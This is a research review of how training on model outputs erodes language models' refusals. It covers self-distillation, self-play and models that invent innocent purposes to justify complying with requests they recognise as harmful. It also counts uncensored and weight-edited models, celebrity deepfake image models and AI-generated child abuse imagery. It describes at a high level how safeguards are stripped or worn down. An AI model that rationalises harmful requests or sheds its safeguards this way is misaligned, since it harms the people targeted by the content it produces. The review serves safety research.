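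Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the teacher's choice of words, and that each update builds on the last change. Suppose the cue multiplies the odds of a compliant opening by 1.5 and the student learns to match the teacher exactly. Odds of 1 to 999 become 1.5 to 999 after one round, and stay there if the teacher is frozen. If each student becomes the next teacher, the cue multiplies the odds by 1.5 again every round, and after 17 rounds about half of all answers would open compliantly.

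This explains why the teacher has to change, but not why the models became more compliant. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the praise or the owl remark to the original models, compliance stayed level or fell. If that effect had compounded, the models would have become safer. They may have become more compliant because refusals begin in only a few ways, such as "I'm sorry", so a steady drift in wording in any direction is likely to lead away from those openings. The instruction not to help would be an exception because it pushes the model towards them.

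The measurements fit this explanation reasonably well. As training went on, the model's word probabilities moved further from their original values, mostly in the first few words of each answer. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues present it as a hypothesis, and they don't know which properties of a cue make it harmful.

Self-distillation can also make a model safer. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), the student receives a harmful request disguised to get past its safeguards, while the teacher receives the plain request and refuses it. The student learns to refuse the disguised version, and training on ordinary prompts limits unwanted changes.

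### Self-play training

In self-play training, a model sets itself problems and learns from its attempts to solve them. A method called Absolute Zero does this without any supplied examples, by having one model alternate between writing programming problems and solving them. A computer runs the code to check the answers. The model earns a reward for correct solutions and for problems of a useful difficulty, and reinforcement learning makes the rewarded behaviour more likely.

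*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared four published Absolute Zero models with the Qwen2.5 models they were trained from. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by between 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points. The smallest drop is only 18 answers, but all four models also became less safe on SALAD-Bench, which has over 21,000 questions. Before self-play, the two coding models refused about a third of requests for malicious code. Afterwards, one refused 5% and the other 0.6%.

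Only 64% to 71% of the original models' HarmBench answers were safe. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) started with safety-trained models instead: Qwen3-4B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. It trained them with Absolute Zero and a second method, EVOL-RL, in which a model writes several answers to each reasoning problem and training favours those with above-average rewards. The models refused 96% to 99% of 520 harmful requests before this training and about 70% to 75% after 500 steps.

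The decline slowed. The models lost 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps. In a much longer run, Gemma-2-2B still refused 61% of the requests after 5,000 steps, so most of its loss came in the first tenth of the training. That looks more like a safeguard wearing down than harm that compounds. Liu and colleagues don't report a control that trained for as long on a fixed set of problems, so it isn't clear how much the self-play loop contributed to the decline.

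To fix this, they protected the parts of the model most responsible for refusals. They broke down the model's internal activity into simpler features and identified the 1.2% to 1.8% that contributed most to refusing. Switching these off in Llama cut refusals from 96% to 49%, while changing random features had no consistent effect. They then penalized any change in the activity of the refusal features during self-play training. Refusal rates stayed above 95% even after 5,000 steps, and the models improved at reasoning almost as much as without the penalty.

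This protection may make models less useful to ordinary users. Liu and colleagues report only that the protected models refused fewer than 18% of harmless requests, which could still be a lot. They also give two different values for the penalty's strength, so it is hard to know which value produced which result.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that groups of models which learn only from one another must eventually lose their safety. Their proof treats human safety standards as information that the models received at the start. Without outside correction, later models can't contain more of that information than earlier ones:

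information in generation t + 1 ≤ information in generation t

This is correct under their assumptions, but it doesn't show that the loss is inevitable, because the two sides can be equal. Models could also lose information about human standards without becoming more harmful, for example by refusing everything.

### Shallow safeguards or optimisation pressure?

There are two main explanations for why harmless training removes refusals. One is that safety training changes little more than the first few words of an answer, so a small shift in those words is enough to undo it. The other is that training a model to succeed at a task wears away any behaviour the task doesn't reward.

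Shao and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They inspected the problems and solutions from self-play and found only harmless programming tasks. They then used ordinary fine-tuning, without rewards, to train the original model on the correctly solved problems. Safe answers fell from 70.5% to 63.5% with self-play and to 52.25% with ordinary fine-tuning. Shao and colleagues conclude that optimisation pressure may be the main cause, though they call the test preliminary.

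I think the result is evidence against optimisation pressure as the cause, at least if the term means the pursuit of rewards, because removing the rewards made the loss of safeguards worse. The result doesn't rule out the data as a cause, because both methods used the same kind of data, and harmless examples can still teach a model to comply with any request. But it does make it unlikely that the model learned from openly harmful examples.

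Compliance rose in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments even though the training involved no rewards for success at a task. Rewards also don't always reduce safety. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers maintained or improved safety on five sets of harmful requests.

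Their theory helps to explain how this is possible. Suppose that a model can answer a prompt in several ways, each with a chance g of earning the reward and a chance s of being safe. As in the theory of selection, ideal training multiplies the probability of each way by e^(g/β), where β is again the penalty for straying. The average safety then changes by

covariance of s and e^(g/β) / average of e^(g/β)

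If safe and unsafe answers are equally likely to earn the reward, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. But this calculation treats each prompt separately, so it can't capture how training on mathematics might change a model's answers to harmful requests. The losses in safety Liu and colleagues measured show that this effect can be large.

Overall, the ablations support the explanation that safeguards are shallow. Models can stop refusing without task rewards, and task rewards don't always make them stop. The change is also concentrated in the first few words, which fits this explanation. But shallowness only explains why refusals are easy to remove, and some part of the training must still push the model away from them. Fine-tuning on the 20 safe answers didn't have this effect, presumably because most of those answers were refusals or warnings.

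### Models can recognise harm and still comply

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied the internals of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They tested published open models that had received extra training in mathematics, science or programming. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT's requests before this training and to between 60% and 95% afterwards. Much of the training data came from sources other than the models themselves, so this isn't evidence about self-training loops, but it helps to show how harmless training can affect safeguards.

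When asked, the models still labelled at least 95% of the requests as unsafe. This result alone doesn't show that they could tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because all the requests were harmful and a model that labelled everything unsafe would have scored 100%. Their written reasoning is stronger evidence that they recognised the harm. In the reasoning for roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, the model noted that the request was harmful and then assumed an innocent purpose that the user had never mentioned.

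To test whether these excuses mattered, Yong and Bach stopped one model after it wrote an excuse and had it write a different sentence instead. The excuses increased the internal activity associated with compliance and reduced the activity associated with seeing a request as harmful. The replacement sentences changed neither by much. When Yong and Bach artificially strengthened the harm-related activity, refusals returned.

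Harmless training can make a model more likely to comply without necessarily erasing what it learned about harm, and its excuses then remove its remaining resistance. This complicates the idea that safety depends on the first few words, since these models often began by recognising that a request was harmful. It may also explain why repair can take few examples. When Yong and Bach added 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to 1,000 science and mathematics examples, the model refused more than 95% of harmful requests.

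### Fewer refusals, but not necessarily more abuse

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the word "misalignment" in their title, but they measured whether models comply with harmful requests. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues tested whether the models insult people unprompted or express harmful aims in ordinary conversation. Experiments by Betley and colleagues and by Hawkins and colleagues showed that a model can lose its refusals without becoming broadly misaligned or much more toxic.

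Shao and colleagues did find one change that went beyond refusals. A computer-operating agent stopped avoiding phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal information, after it trained on tasks of increasing difficulty. Across 140 risky tasks, the share it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The agent became less cautious, but there is no sign that it had a goal of causing harm.

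The difference matters for repeated training because the refusal rate can't fall below zero, so any harm that kept growing would need another cause. But a model that no longer refuses will write abusive text for anyone who asks, which makes the first step of the toxic loop easier.

### Would this happen in community fine-tuning?

Some models that people can download have lost safeguards by accident. Yong and Bach, as well as Shao and colleagues, tested published models that other teams had trained to be better at reasoning or programming. But most of these teams were companies or research groups, and I found no measurements of how often hobbyists use self-play or recursive self-distillation.

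The effect that Abdel Sadek and colleagues found required a changing teacher, which ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed file of examples lacks. They also updated all of the model's weights, so the effect might be weaker with LoRA. And someone who wants to remove a model's refusals has no reason to use this indirect method, since ten harmful examples can remove most of them.

A model is more likely to lose its safeguards by continually learning from its conversations. Users sometimes make harmful requests, so the training data would include refused requests and polite replies. When a quarter of the prompts were harmful, compliance rose sharply in three of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' four tests, but it fell when Qwen3 learned from answers it had written without the cue. Real conversations probably contain a much smaller share of harmful requests, and nobody seems to have tested how small that share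 can be before the effect disappears.

Self-training may also turn into self-distillation without anyone planning it. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that this happens when training continues after a model has nothing useful left to learn from its own data. It is unknown whether refusals would then decline.

A model's refusals may also weaken as successive people fine-tune it for harmless purposes, each weakening them a little and passing the result on to the next. None of these experiments put a model through several unrelated fine-tunes, but the slowing decline in Liu and colleagues' long run suggests that the first few might cause most of the damage.

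People who publish derivatives could repair some of this loss of safety, but not always all of it. Shao and colleagues trained one self-play model on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers, which raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still short of the original 64%. Anyone who doesn't test for refusals may not notice the loss, because the model's other abilities can stay the same or improve.

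## How do altered open models spread, and is a loop visible among them?

Public repositories hold thousands of altered open-weight models, so they are a natural place to look for harm compounding outside the laboratory. Most of the spread visible there is copying. Some people have also turned an altered model's output into training data, but no one has documented a chain in which this happened twice in a row.

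### Three counts of uncensored models

Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, held over 2 million by September 2025. Three studies have counted the uncensored language models on it, but none covers image generators.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, gathered 17,104 language models, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored". They linked these models in a graph to their parent models and to 1,309 training datasets. They labelled 2,436 of the models from their descriptions and tags, then trained a neural network to label the rest. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, selected models by keyword alone. The security company 10a Labs, in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), gathered 17,727 candidates through keywords and the pages of known producers, then used GPT-5 to sort them.

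| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Up to July 2025 | Up to September 2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Uncensored models | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,182 |
| Compressed or repackaged copies | 8,647 | At least 4,609 | 8,164 |
| Merges of several models | 744 | No separate count | 547 |
| Altered by training or editing | 2,168 | No separate count | 3,471 |

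(The categories in the first column overlap slightly, and about 2% of those models fit none of them. 10a Labs also found 178 datasets that it classed as malicious.)

Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 models and Sokhansanj counted 8,608, but the two totals measure different things. Lin and colleagues included any model without effective safeguards, even if it had never had safety training. Their models had about 179 million downloads in total, and nearly half of those went to just ten models. Seven of the ten were ordinary releases from the company Mistral AI and the research group EleutherAI, including the most downloaded, the base model Mistral-7B, with 20 million downloads. Sokhansanj's models had 43.1 million downloads in total, not many more than a single popular Qwen model.

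For the first count, Lin and colleagues examined only the 17,104 models that their searches had found. Readers could mistake it for a complete scan because the paper sets it beside the 700,000 language models that Hugging Face hosted in mid-2024. Dividing 11,598 by either 17,104 or 700,000 gives a poor estimate of how common uncensored models are.

The newest count depends heavily on its dates. According to 10a Labs, producers published about 89 newly altered models a month until the end of October 2025 and about 338 a month afterward. A count that stopped in October would have included roughly 2,000 originals instead of 3,471.

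Each method also has its own source of error. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay" and "unlock", which can match models with intact safeguards. GPT-5 rejected 30% of 10a Labs' candidates, but nobody checked its decisions by hand, so its error rate is unknown. The network that Lin and colleagues trained matched 98.9% of their labels for models, but those labels came largely from the descriptions the network read, so this mainly shows that it could recognise what publishers say about their models.

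Tests of the models themselves are more convincing. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful prompts to 84 models labelled uncensored and 22 labelled censored. Those labelled uncensored answered 69% of the prompts without refusing, and those labelled censored answered 23%. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. One unaltered model complied with 39%, so the other four averaged about 14%. Sokhansanj's selection of altered models favoured large and recent ones from each family, so the 20 were not a random sample. The journal published a two-page notice on Sokhansanj's article in January 2026, so these figures may not be final.

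Excluding compressed copies leaves about 3,000 models in Lin and colleagues' count and about 4,000 in 10a Labs' count. These numbers are reasonably consistent, given the surge after October 2025. Hugging Face seems to have held a few thousand distinct uncensored models by early 2026, and two or three times as many copies of them.

### Copies reach more people but are no more harmful

The spread of an altered model can be measured by its breadth, which is the number of copies of the same model, and its depth, which is the number of times in succession that a model has learned from an altered model's output. Breadth lets more people use a harmful model, but harm can compound through the loop only if there is depth.

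The censuses mostly show breadth, in the form of multiple copies of the same original. A typical copy is a compressed version, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a home computer. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 such copies for each original. A few prolific sources raise that average. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies by other people, and without that producer's models the average would be about 1.9. In another case, a company commissioned an uncensored model for its own commercial service, and volunteers published 73 repackaged versions of it.

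Producing and copying altered models are largely separate activities. Of at least 1,055 producers, 61% published only one uncensored model and 24% also repackaged models. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of copies. The largest takes requests from the public, so users influence which altered models become easy to run. This is a kind of selection, but only among finished models, and no model is trained on users' choices.

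Lin and colleagues tested whether harm changes as people modify and share models. They compared 12 randomly chosen uncensored models of each kind with the models they came from. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each group answered without refusing.

| How people made the new model | Source models | New models |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Direct editing of weights | 12.5% | 68.0% |
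| Merging | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

Compressed copies were slightly less compliant than their sources and merges slightly more, but 12 models of each kind are too few to conclude much from either difference. The large increases in compliance came from training and editing. The source models in those two groups refused most harmful prompts, which suggests that people usually start from a model with working safeguards rather than one somebody else has already uncensored.

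Merging combines the weights of several models, so the merged model's rate would normally fall between those of its ingredients. In one example, merging models with rates of 85.5% and 47.3% produced one with a rate of 58.2%. The most compliant of the 20 altered models Sokhansanj tested was a merge, and it complied more often than one of its ingredients, which was also in the test. This apparent exception isn't good evidence that merging adds harm, because the other ingredients may have been more compliant still.

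The number of copies probably overstates how much people use them. In Sokhansanj's data, compressed models made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. The download figure is probably too low, because the same article attributes 21.5% of downloads to a single account, which 10a Labs lists as the largest repackager. Both figures leave out copies on other sites. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had spread to at least one of five other platforms.

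### Applications

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. GPT-5 classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their purpose was hacking, fraud, malware or content that specifically exploits missing safeguards. The rest, including many general chatbots and tools for processing documents, could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

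An earlier search by Lin and colleagues produced a much lower share. Two security specialists reviewed GitHub projects by hand. Of the 229 found to use uncensored models, 14 (6%) were judged malicious, all for "not safe for work" role-play or storytelling. The later search covered a longer period and used a broader definition, so the difference doesn't show that the malicious share has quadrupled.

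New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The increase began before the surge in newly altered models. One old family of uncensored models accounted for 30% of the applications, largely because it was easy to install. This is further evidence of breadth, since developers reused familiar models more often than they sought out the newest. Applications also produce a lot of text, some of it harmful, but the searches don't show whether anyone collects it for training.

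### Long family trees

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the recorded family links among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Some lines reach nearly 40 generations, but most family trees are broad and shallow. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants. Eighteen came directly from the original, and only two of those had descendants of their own.

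Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a model and a fine-tuned version of it. In 40,922 cases, or about 21%, the parent was also a fine-tuned version of another model. In 10,965 cases, or about 6%, the grandparent was too. So people regularly build on each other's fine-tunes, and this kind of continued training seems the most likely to let harm accumulate.

Downloads give a similar impression. Longpre and colleagues had annotators trace the ancestry of 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads from Hugging Face. About 7% of these downloads went to models at least two derivations away from an original. The exact share is uncertain because the paper's breakdown of methods used in a second round adds up to 16%, not 7%.

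Both studies cover models of every type, most of which have nothing to do with removing safeguards. More importantly, they trace inherited weights, not training on another model's outputs. Compressing a fine-tuned model adds a generation to the family tree, though it hardly changes the model's behaviour. If someone trained a clean copy of Llama on thousands of pages written by an uncensored Mistral derivative, the tree would show only Llama as the parent. The number of generations therefore doesn't show how many rounds of retraining on harmful outputs led to a model, which could be none after 40 generations or several after one.

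### Much recent uncensoring needs no toxic data

People can also remove refusals by editing a model's weights directly, without training it on harmful answers. This approach used to be less common than training. In mid-2025, Lin and colleagues counted 1,620 models altered by training and 548 altered by direct editing.

That changed in late 2025, when a developer released a program that automated the editing and greatly reduced the skill needed. In its first month, the program accounted for 55.5% of the newly altered models that 10a Labs found, and in early 2026 for 54%. The total share for direct editing must be higher, since people also edit weights with other tools. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, says that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 directly edited models, compared with about 600 in 2024. According to NCITE, a counterterrorism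 research consortium supported by the US government, directly edited models outnumbered those altered in other ways. The figure of 6,000 probably includes many repackaged copies, because 10a Labs had found only 3,471 originals of all kinds a few months earlier.

This is strong evidence against the loop as the main source of uncensored models. The loop requires training on harmful output, and most of the new models are made without it. They also tend to start from a developer's official release. One producer altered models from 72 different families in 79 days. Sokhansanj found that bursts of new uncensored models followed major releases, and 10a Labs found that the share based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mainly because Alibaba's Qwen models had become widely used. Because producers keep starting from new releases, harm has little opportunity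 to build up over generations.

Direct editing could still help start a loop by supplying models that will write the harmful training data. Training is also still in use, and some of the most compliant models in Sokhansanj's test combined direct editing with further fine-tuning.

The contribution of direct editing to toxic language is less clear. Hawkins and colleagues found that a Gemma derivative with its refusals removed was barely more toxic than the original. But editing may change more than refusals. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR that some edited models cheerfully encourage users who ask about building a bomb. His account is an anecdote from demonstrations, and it doesn't establish whether the editing caused the enthusiasm or only exposed the eager manner that many chatbots already have.

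### GPT-4chan

GPT-4chan is the best-known case of a toxic model's output being posted back to the source of its training data. In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on millions of posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan notorious for hateful and extremist content. The model learned to imitate the board's racist, sexist and homophobic style. Kilcher then had it post on the same board without telling users they were talking to a machine. He also published the model on Hugging Face, which later removed it.

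The model learned its toxicity from text that people wrote, as GPT-2 did from toxic web documents. It then produced toxic text of its own, which its posts put in front of other people. A loop would also require someone to train another model on those posts, and no such model is known.

Someone could have trained a later model on this model's posts without noticing. The posts were anonymous and looked like the human posts around them, so anyone who later collected text from the board would have picked up both. Lin and colleagues found 28 toxic datasets that people had assembled from online platforms, including Reddit and role-play forums, so this kind of collection does occur. But the model's posts would be mixed with far more human posts in the same style, so even if a later model did train on them, it would be very hard to tell what they had added.

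The census by Lin and colleagues contains a similar case, except that the model's output wasn't posted back to a forum. Someone fine-tuned a small open model on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. It answered nearly all of 192 hateful prompts, while two ordinary chatbots refused over 90% of them. The comparison doesn't show how much the fine-tuning contributed, because the small model had no safety training to begin with and the researchers didn't report its score before fine-tuning. This was again a first-generation model trained on human text.

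### Models that learned from an uncensored model

The clearest trace of an actual loop is in the training data that Lin and colleagues examined. Among the datasets linked to their models, they identified 398 as toxic. The descriptions gave the following origins:

| Origin of the toxic dataset | Number |
|---|---|
| Written by a language model | 55 |
| Collected from online platforms | 28 |
| Combined or cut from other toxic datasets | 28 |
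| Not stated in these categories | 287 |

Of the 55 written by language models, 11 named an uncensored model as the writer. One of those was a collection of racist text written by an uncensored derivative of Mistral-7B.

Lin and colleagues found their datasets through publishers' statements about what their models were trained on. This implies that at least one published model was trained on each of the 11 datasets, which would complete all four steps of the loop once. But the paper doesn't trace those models individually, so it can't show how harmful they were or whether they were worse than the models that generated their training data.

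The true number is probably higher than 11. The other 44 model-written datasets aren't listed as coming from an uncensored model, but some may have. Some of the 28 datasets from online platforms came from AI role-play services, so they may also contain model-written text. Most of the toxic datasets have no stated origin. Among the 111 with a known origin, about one in ten came from an uncensored model. If the same were true of the rest, the total would be about 40, but this is a rough guess because people who name their sources may differ from people who don't.

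None of this shows a second turn of the loop, in which a model trained on such a dataset generates another dataset and someone trains a further model on it. There is no documented example of this among the uncensored models in the three censuses.

If longer chains exist, they are more likely to involve sexual content than hate. In the census by Lin and colleagues, publishers advertised sexual or other adult role-play in the descriptions of 3,446 models, and hateful or insulting speech in only 238. Some descriptions advertised both. Few publishers seem to be trying to make the most hateful model they can, though a description won't always reveal what a model was for.

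Legitimate developers also commonly train models on another model's output. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on text from its much larger R1 model. Of the five unaltered models Sokhansanj tested, this one complied with the most unsafe requests, at 39%, while each of the others complied with 18% or less. The training may have weakened its safeguards, as harmless fine-tuning often does, but Sokhansanj didn't test the same Qwen model before the training. The case shows that a model trained on another model's output can be released with weak safeguards even when nobody intended to remove them.

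### Records that would reveal a loop

Publishers on Hugging Face can name a model's parent and its training datasets. To detect a loop, they would also need to record which model wrote each dataset, because the connection between two generations may run only through the text. With that information, anyone could calculate a model's depth:

depth = the larger of (parent's depth) and (1 + depth of the altered model that wrote the training data)

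Original models have a depth of 0. The second term applies only if an altered model wrote some of the training data, and if there were several such writers, the deepest one counts. Here is how it would work for a hypothetical family:

| Model | Depth |
|---|---|
| A: an original model fine-tuned on abusive posts by people | 0 |
| Fifty compressed copies of A | 0 |
| B: the original model fine-tuned on A's output | 1 |
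| C: B fine-tuned on its own output | 2 |
| D: C fine-tuned on recipes | 2 |

Depth would show that a loop had run, but not that harm had grown. Model D might even be less abusive than A. To measure growth and explain it, researchers would need to test every generation the same way. They would also need to know how much of each training set came from the altered model, how people selected that material, and which weights the training started from.

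Current records fall well short of this. Lin and colleagues counted 1,620 models that people had made by training or fine-tuning, but only 637 models with listed training datasets. Laufer and colleagues found that about a third of all models on Hugging Face had no written description, and most of these had no recorded relatives. When both a parent and its derivative had descriptions, the parent's was about twice as long on average. The descriptions of about 30% of derivatives contained "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

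Hugging Face began recording publication dates on March 2, 2022 and, as Laufer and colleagues explain, assigned that date to every model already on the site. Lin and colleagues report that the first 36 uncensored models appeared that day, but those models may have been published earlier.

Researchers could test directly for two turns of the loop by searching the graph built by Lin and colleagues, which already links models to the datasets they generated and datasets to the models trained on them. The search would look for paths that run from an uncensored model to a dataset, then to a second model, a second dataset and a third model. Finding such a path would be good evidence that deeper chains exist, but finding none would be much weaker evidence against them, since most toxic datasets have no stated origin and people who train deliberately abusive models may prefer not to say how they did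 it.

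## What do open image generators show?

The censuses of uncensored language models left out image generators, many of whose derivatives generate images of identifiable people. The harm to those people is well documented and growing. However, the growth seems to come from better original models and more users, and there is no documented case of models adding to it by learning from one another's output.

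### Downloadable imitations of real people

The main study of these derivatives is *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), by the team that tested how Dolly affects toxicity. It counted models that people had fine-tuned to generate pictures of a particular real person.

They began with one large site for sharing image models and collected the records of every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". A preliminary check suggested that these models were almost always meant to produce photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, with 14.9 million downloads since the site opened in November 2022.

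They looked more closely at 15,349 derivatives of two popular open model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from that site and Hugging Face. They left out rarely downloaded models and labelled the rest by hand from their names and descriptions. Of these, 2,081 imitated real people, and 96% of those depicted women, judging by the names. Among the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two mixed groups. Most of the 100 imitated actors or musicians, but the full set also included people who were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

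The counts miss models that people keep or share privately, and the larger count depends on uploaders tagging their models accurately. They also show little about how people used the models. Hawkins and colleagues chose not to generate images, for ethical reasons, so they couldn't measure how often the models produced sexual ones. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and 0.2% "nude". The site bans sexual depictions of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to avoid such tags, so the share intended for sexual images may well be higher. None of the model descriptions the team examined mentioned the depicted person's consent.

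Downloads were spread over many more models than in Lin and colleagues' census of uncensored text models. The 100 most popular imitation models accounted for only about 10% of downloads, whereas ten text models accounted for nearly half. This is probably because an imitation model serves people interested in one person, while a single text model without refusals can answer anyone's request. Uploading was more concentrated. About half of the 2,804 uploaders shared one model each, but one uploader shared 975.

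Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. In the hand-labelled sample, 29% of the Flux derivatives imitated real people, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion derivatives. As with uncensored text models, a major release brought a burst of new derivatives but not longer chains of models retrained from one another.

### Abuse images of children

*Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, June 2023) examined the use of open models to make child sexual abuse material. The Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, produced the paper jointly. Open-source developers had made adult images increasingly realistic, and other people had used the same models and techniques to depict children. The paper predicted that generated images indistinguishable from photographs would probably be common in the very near future.

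That prediction has held up. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, first saw AI-generated examples in spring 2023 and published its first report on them that October. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that the foundation's analysts often recognise an image as generated only because they already know the victim it depicts.

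The table combines the foundation's annual figures with its newest ones, from October 2026. It covers only realistic material that meets the legal definition of child sexual abuse imagery.

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated still images | About 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |

The first entry is an estimate. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025 combined. Subtracting the 8,029 found in 2025 leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all still images.

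The foundation found more still images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, a rise usually reported as 40%. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2025 total behind that comparison as 4,512. The foundation's annual figure is slightly higher and would make the rise 38%. Either way, the monthly rate was more than two and a half times that of 2025. But 2025 was a low year for still images, and the number found in the first half of 2026 was still a little below the total for 2024.

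The dip is probably due in part to people switching from still images to video. Several open video models came out in 2025, and the foundation's analysts report seeing this switch. The totals also depend on where the analysts search and what the public reports to them, so they are a poor measure of how much material exists. Generated images made up about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the foundation recorded in 2025, although the true share may be higher if analysts mistake some generated images for photographs.

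The Internet Watch Foundation describes the generated material as increasingly extreme, which is easier to support for videos than for still images. UK law grades abuse imagery from Category A, the most severe, to Category C, and 65% of the 2025 videos were in Category A. The foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts 64% of the 2025 still images in Category C, compared with 47% for 2024 and 2025 together. This implies that only about 36% were in Category C in 2024, so the still images found in 2025 were less severe on average. However, 23% of generated images were in Category A, compared with 15% of other abuse images.

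Children are also reporting more faked images of themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* describes a service that lets children ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports involving images that the child believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images were edited without AI, and some don't meet the legal definition of abuse material.

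### Photographs or generated images?

The training material documented so far consists of photographs of real people. The Internet Watch Foundation states that people often train models on images of real victims, and it found subscription services whose models were clearly based on known victims. Hawkins and colleagues describe models that imitate a particular person as trained on pictures of that person, but their study doesn't establish whether any of those pictures were AI-generated.

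There appears to be no documented case of anyone training another model on generated deepfakes or generated abuse images. In the documented cases, harm passed from photographs to models in a single round of training on human-made data. There is no evidence of it then passing from one image model to another, as it probably did with the text models trained on an uncensored model's output.

This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The foundation's analysts mostly see finished images, not the data used to train the models. They also recognise some generated material because it depicts a victim they know, so they are more likely to identify cases that began with photographs. The experiments with aeroplanes and colour preferences showed that image models can learn from generated pictures, so nothing technical rules out a loop.

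Police or researchers could check whether a model had learned from another model's output by comparing its seized training set with the foundation's list of hashes. A hash is a short digital fingerprint calculated from a file, which lets a computer recognise a known image without anyone looking at it. UK law treats realistic generated images like photographs, and the foundation adds both to its list. A match with an entry that its analysts had identified as generated would be good evidence that the model had learned from another model.

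### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Harmful images can also enter training data by accident. LAION-5B is a collection of more than 5 billion links to pictures on the public web, each with accompanying text. The German non-profit LAION published it for research, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the collection for abuse images, mainly by comparing hashes with databases of known material. Some hashes match only exact copies of a file, while others still match after small changes such as resizing. Thiel also used classifiers and searched for images similar to known ones to find new candidates for outside organisations to check. The researchers did not view the abuse images themselves, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation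 Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

The search found more than 3,000 suspected cases, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024), and outside checks confirmed about a third of them. LAION (2024) puts the confirmed number at 1,008 links, about one in every 6 million. LAION withdrew the collection on the day of the report. It then compared the links with 16.2 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with further hashes from Thiel. In August 2024 it published a new version without the 2,236 links that matched, which included the original 1,008.

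LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links had probably stopped working. But it is an upper bound only for material those organisations already knew about. Dead links still matter, because a link that no longer worked in 2024 may have worked when a developer downloaded the pictures to train a model.

To reduce the risk from unknown material, LAION also removed links that had both suspicious wording and a high score from an automatic classifier. In total, this version has about 65 million fewer links, or 1.1%. People with old copies can delete everything missing from the new version, and because so many links were removed, comparing the two doesn't reveal which few led to abuse images. LAION had filtered the original collection too, but links to abuse images still got through, and it concluded that current filters are not reliable enough without hash lists.

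Removing abuse images doesn't remove every source of harm. Human Rights Watch (2024) found ordinary photographs of 720 Australian and Brazilian children in the collection, and LAION has since removed some of them. It warns that models trained on photographs of real children can produce convincing imitations of any child. Cleaning the data also doesn't change models already trained on it. Fortune (2023) reports that Thiel wanted hosting platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion, though that wouldn't affect existing copies.

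LAION-5B shows that abuse images can enter training data by accident. The images Thiel found there were almost certainly photographs rather than generated images, because the dataset's links came from web crawls that ended in September 2022, several months before the Internet Watch Foundation saw its first generated examples.

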